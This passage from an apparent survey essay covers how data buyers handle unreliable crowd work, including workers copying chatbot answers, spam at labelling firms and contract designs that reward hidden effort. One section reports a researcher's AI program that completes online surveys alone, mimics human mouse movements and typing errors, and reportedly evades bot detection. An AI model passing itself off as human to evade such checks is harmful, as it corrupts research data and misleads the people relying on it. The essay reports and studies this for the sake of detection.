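The second row comes from (70 × 4 + 30² × 1) / 100². The human errors are independent and mostly cancel out, but all 30 model answers share the same error, so averaging doesn't remove it. With ten workers, the buyer gains slightly from the model's accuracy, but with a hundred, the average is about three times as noisy as it would have been without the model's answers. Checking each answer separately would not reveal the problem, because the model's answers are individually more accurate. The buyer has also paid human rates for answers it could have got directly from the model for much less.

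Later figures do not show a clear trend, partly because they count different things. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of Prolific participants said they had used a model to answer open-ended questions (cited in Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*). *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) gives a worst-case figure, not an average, of 45% of submissions in one laboratory's studies. Some respondents there submitted sentences such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

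Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. This is a share of researchers, not of answers, and it probably understates the problem, since the most experienced researchers noticed such use more often (60%). Most of the 44 had relied on an AI-like writing style or unusually fast work, and only five had used detection software. When they found such answers, 57% excluded them, but 14% kept them without special treatment. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

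All of these workers were people who got help from a model, but some responses may involve no person at all. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that answers surveys by itself. It evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. It can also imitate the mouse movements, hesitations and typing errors that some platforms use to recognise humans.

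In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that a program can complete a survey when given the link. They argue that joining a managed panel, building up a believable history and continuing to answer surveys undetected is much harder, and that Westwood did not test this. They also complain that he withheld his code, so others cannot check his result. One co-author works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

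Two attempts to count AI programs completing surveys on real platforms gave different results. Gordon and colleagues detected them in 11% to 16% of responses from MTurk, and in 1% or fewer on every other platform they tested. In an earlier trial, their test flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI programs and none of the 124 completed by humans. Westwood objects that Prolific has not made the test available to outsiders, according to Retraction Watch. Gordon and colleagues also used participants with high approval ratings, so a less selective buyer might receive more AI responses.

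*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests for AI, depending on the platform. Prolific was at the low end and MTurk near the top. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% also failed. If people online fail as often as people tested in person, and the tests catch every AI agent, a failure rate of 6% means that about 4% of participants were AI agents.

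The two teams therefore agree that MTurk is by far the worst platform, but disagree about whether automated respondents are almost absent from the better platforms or make up a few per cent of respondents there. Even on MTurk, the automated respondents may not be language models. The responses that Gordon and colleagues flagged were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas the chatbots they tried on the same survey did better than humans on nearly every measure. Gordon concluded in early 2026 that most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts, but told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

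A data buyer faces the same problem whether a person copies from a model or a program works alone. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* points out that researchers have long taken careful, coherent answers as a sign of good data, and that this is no longer safe. Attention checks were a way to detect low effort, but a worker can now pass them with almost no effort.

### Spam and dismissals at labelling firms

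The best-documented case at a labelling firm concerns Scale AI's work for Google. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a 2025 investigation by the business magazine Inc., which had obtained internal documents. Scale AI was supposed to staff a programme called Bulba Experts with specialists to help train Google's models. For 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what the documents called spam, including "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

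Former contractors told Inc. that many of these people were paid anyway, because Scale AI had too few staff to catch them. Some of those it caught disguised their location and came back. A former manager said that the company did not check whether contributors had the degrees that clients required. Supervisors were advised to check for machine-written text with ZeroGPT, a detection tool. Such tools were not very reliable at the time. A different one, GPTZero, detected six of ten summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues had produced with ChatGPT in 2023.

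A Scale AI spokesperson told Inc. that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards" to remove spam before anything reached customers. This does not entirely contradict the documents, which describe what contributors submitted rather than what Google received. Finding out how much spam reached Google would require comparing the submissions with the files it received.

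The documents' definition of spam also mixes several causes. Gibberish suggests that a contributor never meant to do the work, but incorrect information could equally come from someone who tried and lacked the expertise. Screening for degrees would help with missing expertise but might do little about contributors who never meant to do the work. The company also sometimes misjudged its workers. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports Business Insider's discovery that anyone with the link could open many of the company's working documents. Some classed workers as "high quality" or as suspected of "cheating", and one listed nearly 1,000 contractors whom the company had "mistakenly banned". A client that knows only how many workers its supplier has removed cannot tell how many were removed by mistake.

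Reports from September 2026 suggest that the problem persists. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors who help improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI in that work. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), the agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit them for such shortcuts. The dismissals show that the agencies look for AI use and sometimes believe they have found it, but they don't show how common it is, because the agencies can dismiss only the people they catch, and an audit that relies on writing style may also flag honest contractors.

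Workers often blame the instructions and the time limits. In 2023, contractors who rated answers from Google's chatbot Bard told Bloomberg that they had to follow complicated guidelines at great speed, some for as little as $14 an hour (Popular Science, *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*). *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, lists unclear evaluation standards, time pressure and inadequate training among the workers' complaints.

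Workers and employers each have an obvious reason to blame the other, but the proofreading experiment gives the workers' complaint some support, since changing only the wording altered how much people found. Interviews and leaked documents cannot separate the effect of unclear guidelines from that of carelessness or fraud. A labelling firm could do so with the same kind of test, by giving two randomly chosen groups different versions of the guidelines. If the group with the clearer version makes far fewer errors, carelessness and fraud cannot explain the difference, because both groups should contain about the same number of careless and dishonest workers.

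### Harm that screening does not catch

Data can also pass every check on individual answers and still harm a model trained on it. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that machine-written text is less varied than human writing, may reinforce existing biases, and may contribute to model collapse, in which models deteriorate from training on other models' output. Veselovsky and colleagues add that the unusual answers people give, which machine-written text tends to lack, may be important for training capable models. A summary that keeps more of the keywords could therefore still be the worse purchase for a developer. Neither team trained a model on machine-written answers to measure the harm.

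## How can a buyer pay for effort it cannot see?

A flat fee encourages careless work, and a fee for right answers works only if the buyer knows which answers are right. When the data consists of numbers, such as temperatures or house prices, the buyer can instead base each source's pay on how its figure compares with an estimate based on all the other figures. A buyer that has its own test data can also pay according to how well the finished model performs.

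Some sources have a reason to be careful even without payment because they benefit from the model, as patients do from better medical predictions. *Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates with Strategic Data Sources* (Roussillon, Gast and colleagues, 2022) shows that this motive weakens as the number of sources grows, since each can leave the work to the others. In its model, the variance of an estimate from *n* sources falls more slowly than the usual 1/*n*. If the effort required of a source rises in proportion to the precision of its data, the variance never approaches zero, however many sources join.

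### Payment by distance from the other data

Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2014), in *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, designed a payment rule for a buyer that fits a model to data from several sources. To model house prices, for example, the buyer might ask each source to value one house. The source decides how much effort *e* to spend, measured in money, and returns a figure *y*. As in the model described in the first section, more effort lowers the noise variance, written here as *v*(*e*). The buyer then fits its model to everyone else's data, predicts what this house should be worth, and pays the source

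*c* − *a* × (*y* − prediction)².

The buyer announces *a* and *c* in advance. It leaves the source's own figure out of the prediction, because otherwise an error in that figure would shift the prediction in the same direction and shrink the penalty. *Budget-Constrained Contract Design for Effort-Averse Sensors in Averaging Based Estimation* (Farokhi, Shames and Cantoni, 2015) studies a related rule that rewards each sensor according to its distance from the overall average.

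The gap between *y* and the prediction comes from the source's error and the prediction's error. If these are independent and average zero, the average squared gap is the sum of their variances. Writing *V* for the variance of the prediction, the source can expect to receive

*c* − *a* × [*v*(*e*) + *V*].

The source wants the largest possible payment after subtracting its effort. It cannot change *c*, and *V* depends only on the other sources' data. It therefore adds effort until one more dollar of work saves exactly one dollar of penalty:

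−*a* × *v*′(*e*) = 1,

where *v*′(*e*) is the rate at which the variance changes with effort. This condition contains only *a* and the source's own effort curve, so the buyer can obtain whatever effort it wants by choosing *a*. The other sources' choices affect *V* but not the condition, which makes the chosen effort a dominant strategy.

The buyer then sets *c* so that the expected payment equals the cost of the effort:

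*c* = *a* × [*v*(*e*) + *V*] + *e*.

Each source expects to break even, which just satisfies the participation constraint. No other contract could cost the buyer less, because sources refuse to work for less than the work costs them. The buyer therefore pays the same as it would if it could observe and dictate the sources' effort. It can aim for the effort levels that minimise its own loss from errors plus the sources' costs, which is the social optimum.

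The result holds for linear and polynomial regression, and for other methods whose expected error depends on where the data points lie and how noisy they are, but not on the unknown function being estimated. The buyer needs at least two sources, because with only one it has nothing to compare the data with. A buyer with a fixed budget can use the same payment rule and choose effort levels whose total cost fits the budget. Finding the best effort levels and deciding who should value which house can be very hard to compute, but the payment rule works equally well with an approximate solution.

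### An example with ten thermometers

Suppose ten sources each measure the temperature of the same room, and the buyer averages the readings. Each reading has a noise variance of exp(−2*e*), where *e* is the source's effort, so an idle source has a variance of 1. The buyer loses $1,000 times the mean squared error.

If each reading has variance *v*, the average has variance *v*/10 and errors cost the buyer 100*v*. Each source accounts for a tenth of that, or 10 × exp(−2*e*). Adding the cost of effort, the buyer wants to minimise

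10 × exp(−2*e*) + *e*.

The minimum is where 20 × exp(−2*e*) = 1. The variance there is 0.05, and the effort is half the natural logarithm of 20, or about $1.50.

A source chooses the effort at which 2*a* × exp(−2*e*) = 1, so the buyer gets this effort by setting *a* = 10. Each unit of one source's variance also costs the buyer $10, so each source pays for the loss its noise causes. The average of the other nine readings has variance 0.05/9, or about 0.0056, so *c* = 10 × (0.05 + 0.0056) + 1.50, or about $2.05.

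The table shows one source's average profit, after the cost of its effort.

| Effort | Noise variance | Profit if the other nine work | Profit if the other nine are idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1.000 | −$8.00 | −$9.06 |
| $1.00 | 0.135 | −$0.36 | −$1.41 |
| $1.50 | 0.050 | $0.00 | −$1.06 |
| $2.00 | 0.018 | −$0.19 | −$1.24 |

An effort of $1.50 is best in both columns, but in the last column even that loses money because idle sources make the prediction poor. A source can therefore decide how hard to work without considering the others, but it needs to consider them when deciding whether to take part.

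The buyer pays about $15 in total and loses $5 to errors. If it paid each source a flat $1.50, it would spend the same $15, but the sources would make no effort and errors would cost it $100.

The example assumes the buyer uses all ten sources. With this effort curve, the buyer would do better with two, at a total cost of about $7.20, because a little more effort from one source greatly reduces its variance. Cai and colleagues' full procedure also chooses which sources to use. In a related model, *Parametric Prediction from Parametric Agents* (2016) finds that the buyer should ask only one source to work when costs rise in proportion to effort.

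### Where the assumptions fail

The buyer has to know each source's effort curve. Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings (2019) criticise this as a strong assumption in *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression*. Suppose one source has a worse thermometer than the buyer thinks, with a variance of 2 × exp(−2*e*). Under the same contract it still brings its variance down to 0.05, but this takes $1.84 of effort and it receives only $1.50 on average. If it knows this in advance, it will refuse the contract. A source with an unexpectedly good thermometer, whose variance is half what the buyer thinks, needs only $1.15 of effort and keeps the other 35 cents. In this example, a mistake about the curve leaves quality unchanged but affects which sources take part and which make a profit. The buyer could add 35 cents to *c* to keep the first source, but all the others would get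 the increase too.

Asking sources about their costs raises the problem of hidden quality, which needs different methods. A buyer could also learn from experience. In *Sequential Peer Prediction*, Liu and Chen (2016) let the buyer adjust its prices over many rounds without knowing the workers' skill or costs, but they warn that workers who think ahead may try to mislead the buyer to earn more later.

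The errors also have to be independent. If all ten thermometers come from the same faulty batch and read one degree high, the gaps between them don't show the error, and the buyer pays in full for an average that is one degree too high. The problem is worse with the chatbot answers described in the previous section. If all ten sources submit the same chatbot's answer, every gap is zero, and the buyer pays $20.50 for ten copies of one number.

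Ten people who agreed on a number beforehand would each earn the same $2.05 without doing any work. None would gain by measuring honestly while the others kept to the agreement. *Data-Driven Contract Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Collusion Detection* (2021) finds, in a different model, that sources whose pay is linked can profit by colluding in a one-time deal. A buyer that deals with the same sources indefinitely can use past data to detect collusion and make it unprofitable.

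With both the chatbot and the agreed number, sources submit something other than what they measured. Westenbroek and colleagues, who use the same payment rule, explicitly assume this cannot happen. In their model, a source chooses how careful to be but cannot alter the result. That assumption is reasonable for a sealed sensor, but less so for a person typing numbers into a form.

Even a source that measures honestly may be tempted to adjust its reading. Suppose everyone knows that a room is usually about 20 degrees, with a variance of 4, and a source's thermometer, with a noise variance of 4, reads 24. The best guess at the true temperature, and so at what the other sources will report, is 22. Reporting 22 reduces the source's expected penalty, but the buyer thinks it has received a raw reading, and if every source does the same, the average of their reports ends up too close to 20.

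Chen, Ghavidel and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Estimation in the Presence of Strategic Data Sources*, solve this by asking each source for both its raw reading and its best guess. The buyer pays according to the squared gap between one source's best guess and another source's raw reading. A source's raw reading never affects its own pay, so the source has no reason to falsify it. The buyer can again choose how much effort the sources make and pay only what that effort costs, provided the cost of precision doesn't flatten out too quickly. But honest work is now only a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone writing "20" without looking, much like the two labellers who always answer "yes". If the buyer knows that one source is honest, it can compare everyone else with that source, and honest work becomes a dominant strategy again.

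When sources hand over whole datasets, they may invent some of the data. To discourage this, *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) compares each source's dataset with the pooled data of the other sources. Here too, honesty is at best an equilibrium, and in some cases only an approximate one.

Finally, sources must be willing to lose money. In the thermometer example, the payment is negative whenever the gap exceeds about 0.45 degrees. If errors follow a normal distribution, this happens to a careful source about 5% of the time. A crowdsourcing platform can withhold a worker's fee but can hardly bill the worker. If the buyer instead pays nothing whenever the formula gives a negative amount, an idle source, which is sometimes right by luck, makes an average profit of 48 cents, while a careful one makes only 5 cents. To make working pay better than idling,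 the buyer would have to raise *c* from $2.05 to about $2.80. Each source would then make a profit of nearly 80 cents and still work slightly less than intended. *Buying Opinions* (2022) proves more generally that a buyer need pay a risk-neutral source no more than the cost of gathering the information if the source can lose money, but may have to pay more if the source's losses are limited.

Paying less often helps a lot. If each source supplies 100 readings with independent errors and the buyer pays for them together, a careful source earns about $150. An idle source accumulates about $1,000 in penalties, far more than its $205 in base pay, so it gets nothing even if it is lucky. The buyer needs to add only a little to *c* to make careful work the better choice. Larger batches also help if sources dislike risk, because the payment varies less relative to its average. The payment for one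 reading typically varies by about 80 cents around an average of $1.50, while the payment for 100 readings varies by about $8 around $150.

### Payment by measured accuracy

A buyer with some reliable data of its own can hire a single firm to collect data and train a model, then test the model on examples the firm has never seen. This way, the buyer doesn't need to compare sources with one another.

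Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning*, propose the simplest possible contract, in which the payment is a fixed rate multiplied by the model's accuracy on the test. They assume that with *n* training examples the expected accuracy is

1 − *θ* − *d*/*n*ᵖ,

where *θ* is the error that no amount of data can remove, *d* reflects how complex the model is, and *p* determines how fast more data helps. If perfect accuracy is worth *W* dollars to the buyer and data is cheap enough, they recommend a rate of

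*W* / (*p* + 1)^((*p* + 1)/*p*).

The buyer then keeps at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of what it could have kept by watching and directing the work. Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Suppose perfect accuracy is worth $1 million, each example costs the source $1, and accuracy with *n* examples is 95% minus 1/√*n*. A buyer that could direct the work would order about 6,300 examples, pay $6,300 and keep about $931,000. Under the recommended contract, the buyer pays about $296,000 multiplied by the accuracy achieved. The source collects 2,800 examples, reaches an accuracy of 93.1% and receives about $276,000, nearly a hundred times what the data cost it. The buyer keeps $655,000, or 70% of what it would keep if it could direct the work.

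A rate of only $20,000 would leave the buyer with about $885,000, even though accuracy would drop to 90.4%. But to find that rate, the buyer has to know roughly what examples cost and how much data the model needs. The recommended rate requires only *W* and *p*, along with an assurance that the data isn't too expensive. Not knowing enough to find the better rate costs the buyer about $230,000. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, point out that exactly optimal contracts can be opaque and brittle, which is one argument for a simple rule. But a buyer that knows enough to set a better rate can lose a lot of money by following the simple rule.

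One test example is enough for the guarantee. The buyer could pay $296,000 if the model gets that example right and nothing otherwise. For a given accuracy, the average payment is the same as with a million test examples, and a risk-neutral source cares only about the average. Real firms would probably object to a payment this risky.

#### Bonuses for passing a test

With more test data, the buyer can instead pay a bonus for reaching a pass mark and nothing below it. *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies a buyer that wants the best model it can get on a fixed budget. If the source can choose only between careful and cheap work, the smallest bonus that makes careful work worthwhile is its extra cost divided by the *total variation distance* between the distributions of test results for careful and cheap work. Here that distance is the difference in pass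 rates between the two at the best pass mark.

For example, suppose cheap work costs nothing and gives a model with 80% accuracy, while careful work costs $10,000 and gives 90%.

| Test examples | Pass mark | Careful work passes | Cheap work passes | Smallest bonus | Average payment for careful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 80% | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| 10 | 9 | 74% | 38% | $27,800 | $20,400 |
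| 100 | 86 | 93% | 8% | $11,800 | $10,900 |

With 100 test examples, the buyer pays only about 9% more than the work costs. So test data is valuable to the buyer even if the buyer never trains a model on it. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) apply similar reasoning to the case where people annotate text for language models and their employer can check only a sample of the work.

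A buyer with enough test data to train the model itself would not need the source, but testing a model takes far less data than training it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the amount needed for testing grows only with the logarithm of the model's complexity, while the amount for training grows in proportion to it.

A contract with a single pass mark is still the best when the source can choose among many dataset sizes, provided that higher scores always indicate more data and returns to data diminish in a suitable way. Saig and colleagues tested this on measured learning curves, which record how accuracy rises with the amount of training data. The cheapest contract had a single pass mark in more than 85% of cases, and simple contracts generally cost less than 1% more than the cheapest.

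The buyer still has to know roughly what accuracy to expect. In another experiment, on recognising handwritten digits, the buyer estimated the learning curve from a small pilot dataset. If the estimate was too low, the buyer lost a little accuracy, but if it was even slightly too high, the source did best by using the smallest dataset possible. The table's last contract has the same weakness. If the buyer sets the pass mark at 95 instead of 86, careful work passes only 6% of the time, and no source will spend $10,000 for an average bonus of about $680. A cautious buyer should therefore set the mark too low rather than too high.

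The source often knows more than the buyer about how hard the task is. A source with an easy task can pretend it is hard, do little work and blame the data for the mediocre result. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues work out the best set of contracts for this case. When the task is easy, the buyer pays more than the cost of the work, so that the source has no reason to pretend. When the task is hard, the buyer orders less data than it would if it knew the difficulty, to make pretending less profitable. Both adjustments cost the buyer money, and the loss grows with the buyer's uncertainty about the difficulty.

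#### Many contributors and one test

A buyer can also use test data to pay many small contributors. Richardson and colleagues suggest paying for each data point in proportion to how much adding it reduces the model's test error. The buyer needs to know only an upper limit on the cost of effort, not each contributor's effort curve. Honest reporting is an equilibrium in their model, and if the buyer pays for points one at a time as they arrive, the total payment is limited by the total improvement.

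Early contributors earn more, which encourages people to report promptly, but sources that take equal care earn different amounts. With the thermometers from the first section, the second reading improves the estimate about 55 times as much as the eleventh. If the rate is high enough to cover the eleventh source's effort, the second source makes a large profit.

Every contract of this kind depends on the buyer's test set. If the test photographs were all taken in daylight, a source does best by supplying daylight photographs, even if the buyer also wants the model to work at night. *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* (2020) warns that a biased test set can lead sources to bias their data in the same direction, which makes the data less useful for other purposes. Leave-one-out payments avoid this problem because they need no test set.

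### When an AI model does most of the work

Many annotators now start from an AI model's answer and correct it where necessary. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's finding that keeping people who do such work attentive becomes more expensive as the model improves. If the model is nearly always right, careful checking rarely changes the answer, so paying for right answers does little to reward it.

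Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show that the problem affects every payment based only on accuracy, including payments for agreeing with other annotators. Suppose an annotator who puts in effort *e* catches a fraction *e* of the model's mistakes, at a cost of *e*²/2 dollars. Catching half the mistakes then costs the annotator 12.5 cents per task. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, the buyer must pay $50 for each right answer to make that effort worthwhile. If the model's error rate falls to 0.1%, the price rises to $500. More complicated accuracy-based formulas can slow the increase but not stop it. The result assumes that payments are never negative, so it is partly another consequence of workers being unable to lose money.

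Their solution is for the buyer to plant a wrong suggestion in a small share of tasks and pay the annotator a bonus for correcting it. If 5% of tasks contain a planted mistake, a $10 bonus produces the same effort as the $50 payment. The bonus costs an average of 25 cents per task, however good the model becomes.

The planted mistakes have to resemble errors the model would actually make, so that the annotator can't tell them from real ones. The buyer also has to control the model, because it can't plant mistakes in the answers of a chatbot that workers use secretly. In that case, the buyer can only look for tasks the chatbot gets wrong. Those tasks may be less typical of the data the buyer wants, and they become harder to find as chatbots improve.

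## What happens when several buyers use the same sources?

A source that has measured something carefully can sell the result to every buyer, so each buyer would like someone else to pay for the care. Economists call this free-riding, and it usually leads to too little of the good being produced. In the main model of a data market with several buyers, the buyers do free-ride on each other's payments, but, unusually, the sources put in too much effort.

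### Several buyers with the same payment rule

Westenbroek and colleagues start from the rule that Cai and colleagues designed for a single buyer, who pays a source *c* minus *a* times the squared gap between the figure it reports and a prediction from the other sources' data. In their model, several buyers each announce their own *a* and *c* for every source. The source chooses its effort, takes one measurement and sells it to all of them. Using an earlier version of the model, Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues (2017) showed in *Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources in Competitive Settings* that the source has no reason to send some buyers a worse copy, because the effort is already spent and every contract pays more for accuracy.

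The source responds to the sum of the *a* terms, written here as *A*. It works until

−*A* × *v*′(*e*) = 1,

where *v*(*e*) is again the noise variance at effort *e*. A source facing one buyer with *a* = 20 therefore works exactly as hard as a source facing two buyers with *a* = 10 each. All buyers receive the same quality, whatever each of them paid.

To find the *a* that a buyer will choose, let *g* be the buyer's loss from errors per unit of a source's variance. In equilibrium, the buyers together pay each source what its effort costs, because if they paid more, one buyer could lower its *c* and still keep the source. Each buyer therefore pays the cost of the effort minus what the other buyers pay, so it can save money by making them pay more.

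Suppose a buyer raises its *a* for one source, and the source's variance falls slightly. The buyer gains in three ways, measured per unit of variance:

- Its own errors cost it *g* less.
- The other buyers' penalties for this source shrink, so they pay the source more. This is worth *R*, the sum of their *a* terms for the source.
- The other buyers' predictions improve, so their penalties for all the remaining sources shrink too, and they pay those sources more. Call this *S*.

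Against these gains stands the cost of the extra effort, which is *A* per unit of variance, or the buyer's own *a* plus *R*. Setting *a* + *R* equal to *g* + *R* + *S* gives the equilibrium condition

*a* = *g* + *S*.

If *M* buyers each average the readings of *N* sources, *S* is easy to calculate. The prediction for one source is the average of the other *N* − 1 readings, so each reading's variance enters it with a weight of 1/(*N* − 1)². There are *N* − 1 such predictions for each of the *M* − 1 other buyers, which makes *S* equal to *a* × (*M* − 1)/(*N* − 1). The condition then becomes

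*a* = *g* / (1 − (*M* − 1)/(*N* − 1)).

### Why the sources work too hard

The table uses the ten thermometers from the previous section, where *g* is $10 and a reading's variance is exp(−2*e*). At the social optimum, *A* would equal *M* × *g*, the combined value of accuracy to all buyers. The last column shows how far the total cost (errors plus effort) exceeds the lowest possible.

| Buyers | Each buyer's *a* | *A* in equilibrium | *A* at the social optimum | Effort per source | Optimal effort | Extra cost |
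|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | $1.50 | $1.50 | 0% |
| 2 | 11.25 | 22.5 | 20 | $1.90 | $1.84 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 18 | 90 | 50 | $2.60 | $2.30 | 2.6% |
| 8 | 45 | 360 | 80 | $3.29 | $2.54 | 12% |
| 9 | 90 | 810 | 90 | $3.70 | $2.60 | 21% |
| 10 | none | none | 100 | none | $2.65 | no equilibrium |

With eight buyers, only 10 of each buyer's 45 reflects what accuracy is worth to it. Each buyer adds the other 35 because better readings from one source make the seven other buyers pay more to the remaining nine sources. All eight buyers do this to one another, so none gains. The sources only break even, and the buyers' total cost is $34.01, when the optimum would have cost them $30.38.

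The extra pay that other buyers give the same source (*R*) compensates for the benefit they get from the improvement, so it causes no distortion and the usual free-riding on quality does not appear. If this pay were the only link between buyers, each would set *a* equal to *g* and effort would be optimal. If the buyers instead put fixed sums into a common fund that could buy accuracy directly, each would stop contributing once another dollar saved it less than a dollar in errors. The sources would then work only as hard as they do for one buyer, and the total cost would be about 7% above the optimum with two buyers and 81% above with eight. The payment rule does waste effort, but in this example it wastes much less than ordinary free-riding would.

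In 2017, Westenbroek and colleagues gave two explanations for the excess. The first is the mechanism just described, in which buyers influence each other's payment contracts to their own advantage. The second is that buyers ignore how their improved estimates hurt competitors. The second cannot be the main cause, because the excess also occurs when no buyer cares how well the others do, as in the table.

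The model allows for rivalry by having each buyer lose a fraction of whatever its competitors gain from accuracy. If two buyers each lose half, *g* falls from 10 to 5, because better data from a shared source also helps the other firm. If each loses as much as the other gains, *g* is zero and neither will pay for any accuracy. The social optimum falls in the same way, since it counts only buyers and sources. The firms' customers may well prefer two accurate models, so some of the "excess" effort could benefit them.

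Westenbroek and colleagues prove that equilibrium is efficient only if no source's pay depends on another source's noise. Buyers that use linear regression never meet this condition, because they predict each source's figure from other sources' data. Comparing the figure with that prediction lets a single buyer pay for hidden effort, but it causes the waste when there are several buyers. Buyers that could compare each figure with an answer they already knew would avoid the waste, because *S* would be zero.

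### No equilibrium, or infinitely many

In the averaging example, an equilibrium exists only if there are fewer buyers than sources. With ten buyers and ten sources, each buyer's best *a* is 10 more than the *a* the others choose. This can't be true for every buyer at once, so they keep outbidding each other.

For the general case, Westenbroek and colleagues put the links between sources' payments in a matrix and show that an equilibrium exists only if the matrix's spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue) is below 1. The same condition appears in Wassily Leontief's model of an economy whose industries use each other's products, where it ensures that the industries do not use up more than they make. The condition does not depend on how much the buyers value the data, as long as they value it enough for the sources to take part, so buyers who would all benefit from a deal may still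 find no stable set of contracts.

The 2017 paper illustrates the breakdown with two buyers who each fit a straight line to readings from two sources. As the measuring points move closer together, the line becomes harder to estimate and the *a* terms grow without limit. Under the paper's formulas, the ratio of actual to optimal cost approaches 2, because effort rises only with the logarithm of *a*, although Westenbroek and colleagues state that the ratio goes to infinity.

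Real sources cannot work infinitely hard, and a limit on effort guarantees that an equilibrium exists, though it may be a bad one. For example, if ten thermometer owners can each spend at most $5, ten buyers push them all to that limit. The optimum is $2.65 each, and the total cost is 59% higher than at the optimum. There may also be several equilibria with different levels of effort.

#### Who pays

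When effort has no limits and an equilibrium exists, it determines how hard every source works but not how the buyers split the payments. Similarly, if two people share a $20 taxi and one offers $5, the other's best offer is $15. If one offers nothing, the other's best offer is $20. Every split of the fare is an equilibrium, because anyone who offered less would lose the taxi.

With two buyers and ten thermometers, the sources' effort costs $19.03 in total. Both buyers receive the same data, but one may pay all of this cost and the other nothing on average. Including the cost of its errors, the paying buyer then bears $21.26, more than the $19.98 it would bear as the only buyer. The other buyer bears $2.22.

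Wadhwa and Dong (2020), in *Failure of Equilibrium Selection Methods*, tried two of game theory's methods for choosing among many equilibria. The first rules out an equilibrium if some feasible change in everybody's contracts would lower the sum of the buyers' costs, to a first approximation. Moving a dollar of the bill from one buyer to another leaves the sum unchanged, so if one split of the bill passes, they all do. The second compares how much each buyer would save if a source accepted a dollar less, and requires these savings to be in a fixed proportion. Each buyer would save exactly one dollar whatever the split, so this method cannot choose between splits either.

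Their proof covers any contract with a fixed part and a part that depends on results, including payment by gold questions. Wadhwa and Dong had expected that different contracts might solve the problem but concluded that this was unlikely. Buyers in a real market settle on some split, perhaps because one arrived first or bargains harder. The model includes neither order of arrival nor bargaining strength, so it cannot predict what each buyer pays.

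The prediction of excess effort also assumes that each buyer knows how every other buyer turns data into estimates, which Westenbroek and colleagues admit competitors are unlikely to reveal. A buyer without this knowledge could not calculate how its contracts affect its rivals' payments, so the excess effort might be smaller in practice. Buyers need to know much less to be tempted to let someone else pay.

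In markets for data that already exists, the ability to sell the same data to several buyers can reduce what sources earn. *Competing Data Intermediaries* (Ichihashi, 2019) models companies that buy personal data from consumers and resell it to other firms. If the companies pay well, consumers sell the same data to several of them, and competition between those companies lowers the resale price. The companies foresee this and offer little, so consumers gain little from having several buyers, even though they are the only source of the data.

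### Harm from rivals' purchases

A buyer can also lose money because of what a competitor buys. Hossain and Chen give the example of two trading firms, one dealing in shares and the other in currencies. They want different data, but they compete for staff and investors, so a purchase that makes one firm more profitable hurts the other.

In a market where prices are fixed and sellers cannot refuse a customer, a buyer has no way to reduce the harm it suffers if that harm depends only on what others buy. Its dominant strategy is then to buy whatever benefits it most, which can leave every buyer with no net gain. Suppose each of five firms would gain $100,000, after paying the seller, from its favourite dataset and $99,000 from another one. When a firm buys its favourite, each of the other four loses $25,000, while the alternative harms nobody. All five buy their favourites and end up with nothing,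 although they could have had $99,000 each.

Hossain and Chen propose that the marketplace estimate how much harm each buyer causes and suffers, and charge the buyer a fraction *α* of the difference. Buyers who suffer more harm than they cause receive money, so the charges add up to zero. In the example, a charge of 10% reduces the gain from a favourite dataset to $90,000, before any compensation. All five firms switch to the alternative, and no money changes hands.

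More generally, if no firm can gain more than $100,000 or cause more than $100,000 of harm, the loss compared with the best outcome is at most (1 − *α*) × $100,000 per firm, plus an allowance for errors in the estimates. In a simulation with 57 buyers and 177 sellers in ten categories from Amazon's marketplace, a charge of 60% achieved most of the possible improvement. But the gains and harms were random numbers, because no public dataset records them, so the simulation cannot show how much harm real purchases cause.

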